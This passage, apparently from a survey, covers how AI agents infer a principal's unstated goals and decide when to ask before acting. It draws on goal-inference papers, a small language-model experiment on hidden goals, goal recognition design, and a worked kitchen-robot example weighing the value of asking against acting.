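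Few principals would welcome that question and most would say no, but minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. If the chance of permission is 0.1 for the vase and 0.5 for the window, asking about the vase saves 0.6 on average and asking about the window saves 1.5. The minimax rule makes more sense when the agent has no idea what the principal will allow.

### Finding goals that nobody thought to mention

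*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) considers requirements that people leave out because they assume any plan will meet them. For example, a tourist who wants to see the city centre asks for a route to a museum. They don't mention the centre because they think every route goes through it. The agent knows about the metro and takes them underground, so they don't see the centre.

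For each version of the world the user might have in mind, the method finds the bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal must pass through. It treats all of them as possible unstated subgoals. If the agent can visit them all on the way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it first asks about those it can't reach. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions, assuming the user always answers correctly.

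In three of four kinds of simulated world with 64 states, the method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In the fourth, both methods needed 3.2. Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single targeted question and one that asked about everything. About 69 per cent preferred the robot that asked one question. The other robot asked 22 questions in one scenario and five in the second, so people may simply have disliked being asked so many questions. Participants' answers matched the best course of action only 68 per cent of the time, which casts some doubt on the assumption that users answer correctly.

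In the kitchen, the principal might believe that the only way from the cupboard to the table passes the sink, where anyone carrying plates would rinse them. The photographs show plates on the table whether or not the plates had been rinsed. A robot with another route can still go past the sink and rinse the plates, so it needs to ask only if it can't reach the sink.

### Language models and hidden goals

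In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can detect goals that a user hasn't stated. They generated planning problems in which the user wants two to six facts to hold but has told the robot only some of them. They gave each model the stated goal, a description of the robot's world, the user's mistaken version of it, and the plan the user expected the robot to follow. The true goal is always part of that plan's final state, so the task resembles working out which facts in a given end state the user wants.

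None of the models asked a question when the prompt only requested the user's goals. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions and had another language model, which knew the true goal, play the user. The table compares prompts with otherwise identical wording. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the whole goal and nothing else.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
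| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal in Blocksworld but made Qwen worse in the other four domains. One reason is that, after asking questions, the models more often added facts that weren't part of the goal. The share of Qwen's answers with these additions rose from 11 to 36 per cent.

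These results are hard to interpret because the simulated user sometimes listed the goal outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information. Sikes and Sreedharan tested fairly small models with downloadable weights and leave paid models to future work. The results do show that an agent that asks questions can still draw the wrong conclusion from the answers.

### Moving the observer or changing the room

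In active goal recognition, an agent watching someone at work acts to get better evidence of their goal, for example by choosing where to watch from. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) gives the example of an observer who has one motion sensor and wants to know which of two destinations a person is heading for. A sensor on the path that leads to both will almost certainly go off, but it won't show which one the person has chosen. A sensor on the way to only one of them is informative even if it doesn't go off, because that suggests the person is heading for the other.

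In one experiment, several observers tried to identify which of three places someone on a grid was walking to. In the hardest setting, an observer that updated its beliefs even when it saw nobody, and headed for the walker's most likely position, identified the destination 60 per cent of the time. An observer that searched for the walker but updated its beliefs only when it saw them did so 16 per cent of the time.

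Goal recognition design changes the environment instead. Sarah Keren and colleagues introduced it in 2014, along with a measure called worst-case distinctiveness. *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) explains this measure as the largest number of actions an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. The designer tries to reduce this number without making any goal impossible. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines the measure for a pair of goals as the length of the longest opening sequence that appears in plans for both. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) applies it to people who don't plan optimally, such as those who discount future rewards.

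Suppose someone in the kitchen wants either "cup and plate" or "cup and fork". They might put the cup out first under either goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1. If the principal stores the cup at the back of the cupboard, so that the person has to take out the plate or the fork first, the first item reveals the goal and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0.

This does not help an agent that has only photographs. The finished table shows either a plate or a fork, so the two goals are already distinguishable, and it does not matter how early they could be told apart. The agent also cannot move the camera after the pictures have been taken.

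A change to the room can still help with future photographs if it leads people with different goals to leave the room in different states. Opening the window before someone lays the table would do this, because only someone who wants it closed is likely to close it. Standard worst-case distinctiveness would be a poor guide to such changes, because it measures when people's behaviour starts to differ, not whether the end states differ.

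### Acting before the goal is clear

Often the agent doesn't need to know which candidate goal is right, because copying a photographed state satisfies all 32. In the kitchen, this means putting out the cup, plate and fork and leaving the vase and window alone. The agent can do this without asking any questions, but it may detour around a vase that nobody cares about.

No such plan exists if the agent can't reach such a state. If the window has jammed open, for example, the agent can't achieve half of the candidate goals. It can still lay the table, which is compatible with all of them, and tell the principal about the window.

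The problem is harder when the robot can't lay the table without doing damage. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 paper, describes a robot that can't reach a switch without disturbing something it has no permission to touch. Suppose the kitchen robot is too wide to get past the furniture. It can lay the table only by opening the window, which then jams open, or by knocking over the vase. The principal requires a closed window with probability 0.5 and an intact vase with probability 0.9.

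| Plan | Chance that the result is acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Lay the table and leave the window open | 0.5 |
| Lay the table and break the vase | 0.1 |
| Leave the table bare | Almost 0 |

An agent that maximises its chance of success opens the window, but it doesn't consider how bad a failure would be. If the chance that the principal requires an intact vase were 0.45 instead of 0.9, the agent would break the vase, because it treats the two kinds of damage as equally serious.

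The agent can also defer by asking first and stopping if the answer is no. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is acceptable, L the loss if it isn't, and *c* the cost of asking. If success is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, the two options have these values:

act at once: p − (1 − p) · L

ask first: p − c

Asking is better than acting if *c* is less than (1 − p) · L, and better than giving up if *c* is less than *p*. For the open window, where the loss *L* is 0.4 and the penalty *c* for asking is 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.3 and asking first is worth 0.4. For the vase, where *L* is 20, acting at once is worth −17.9 and asking is worth 0, no better than leaving the table bare. The agent should therefore ask about the window and, if the principal says no, leave the job to them.

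In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues try to minimize the expected number of such questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Their agent has to wait for the answers. If the guests arrive at seven and the principal is still out, a robot that waits will not have set the table, so it would do better to ask before the principal leaves.
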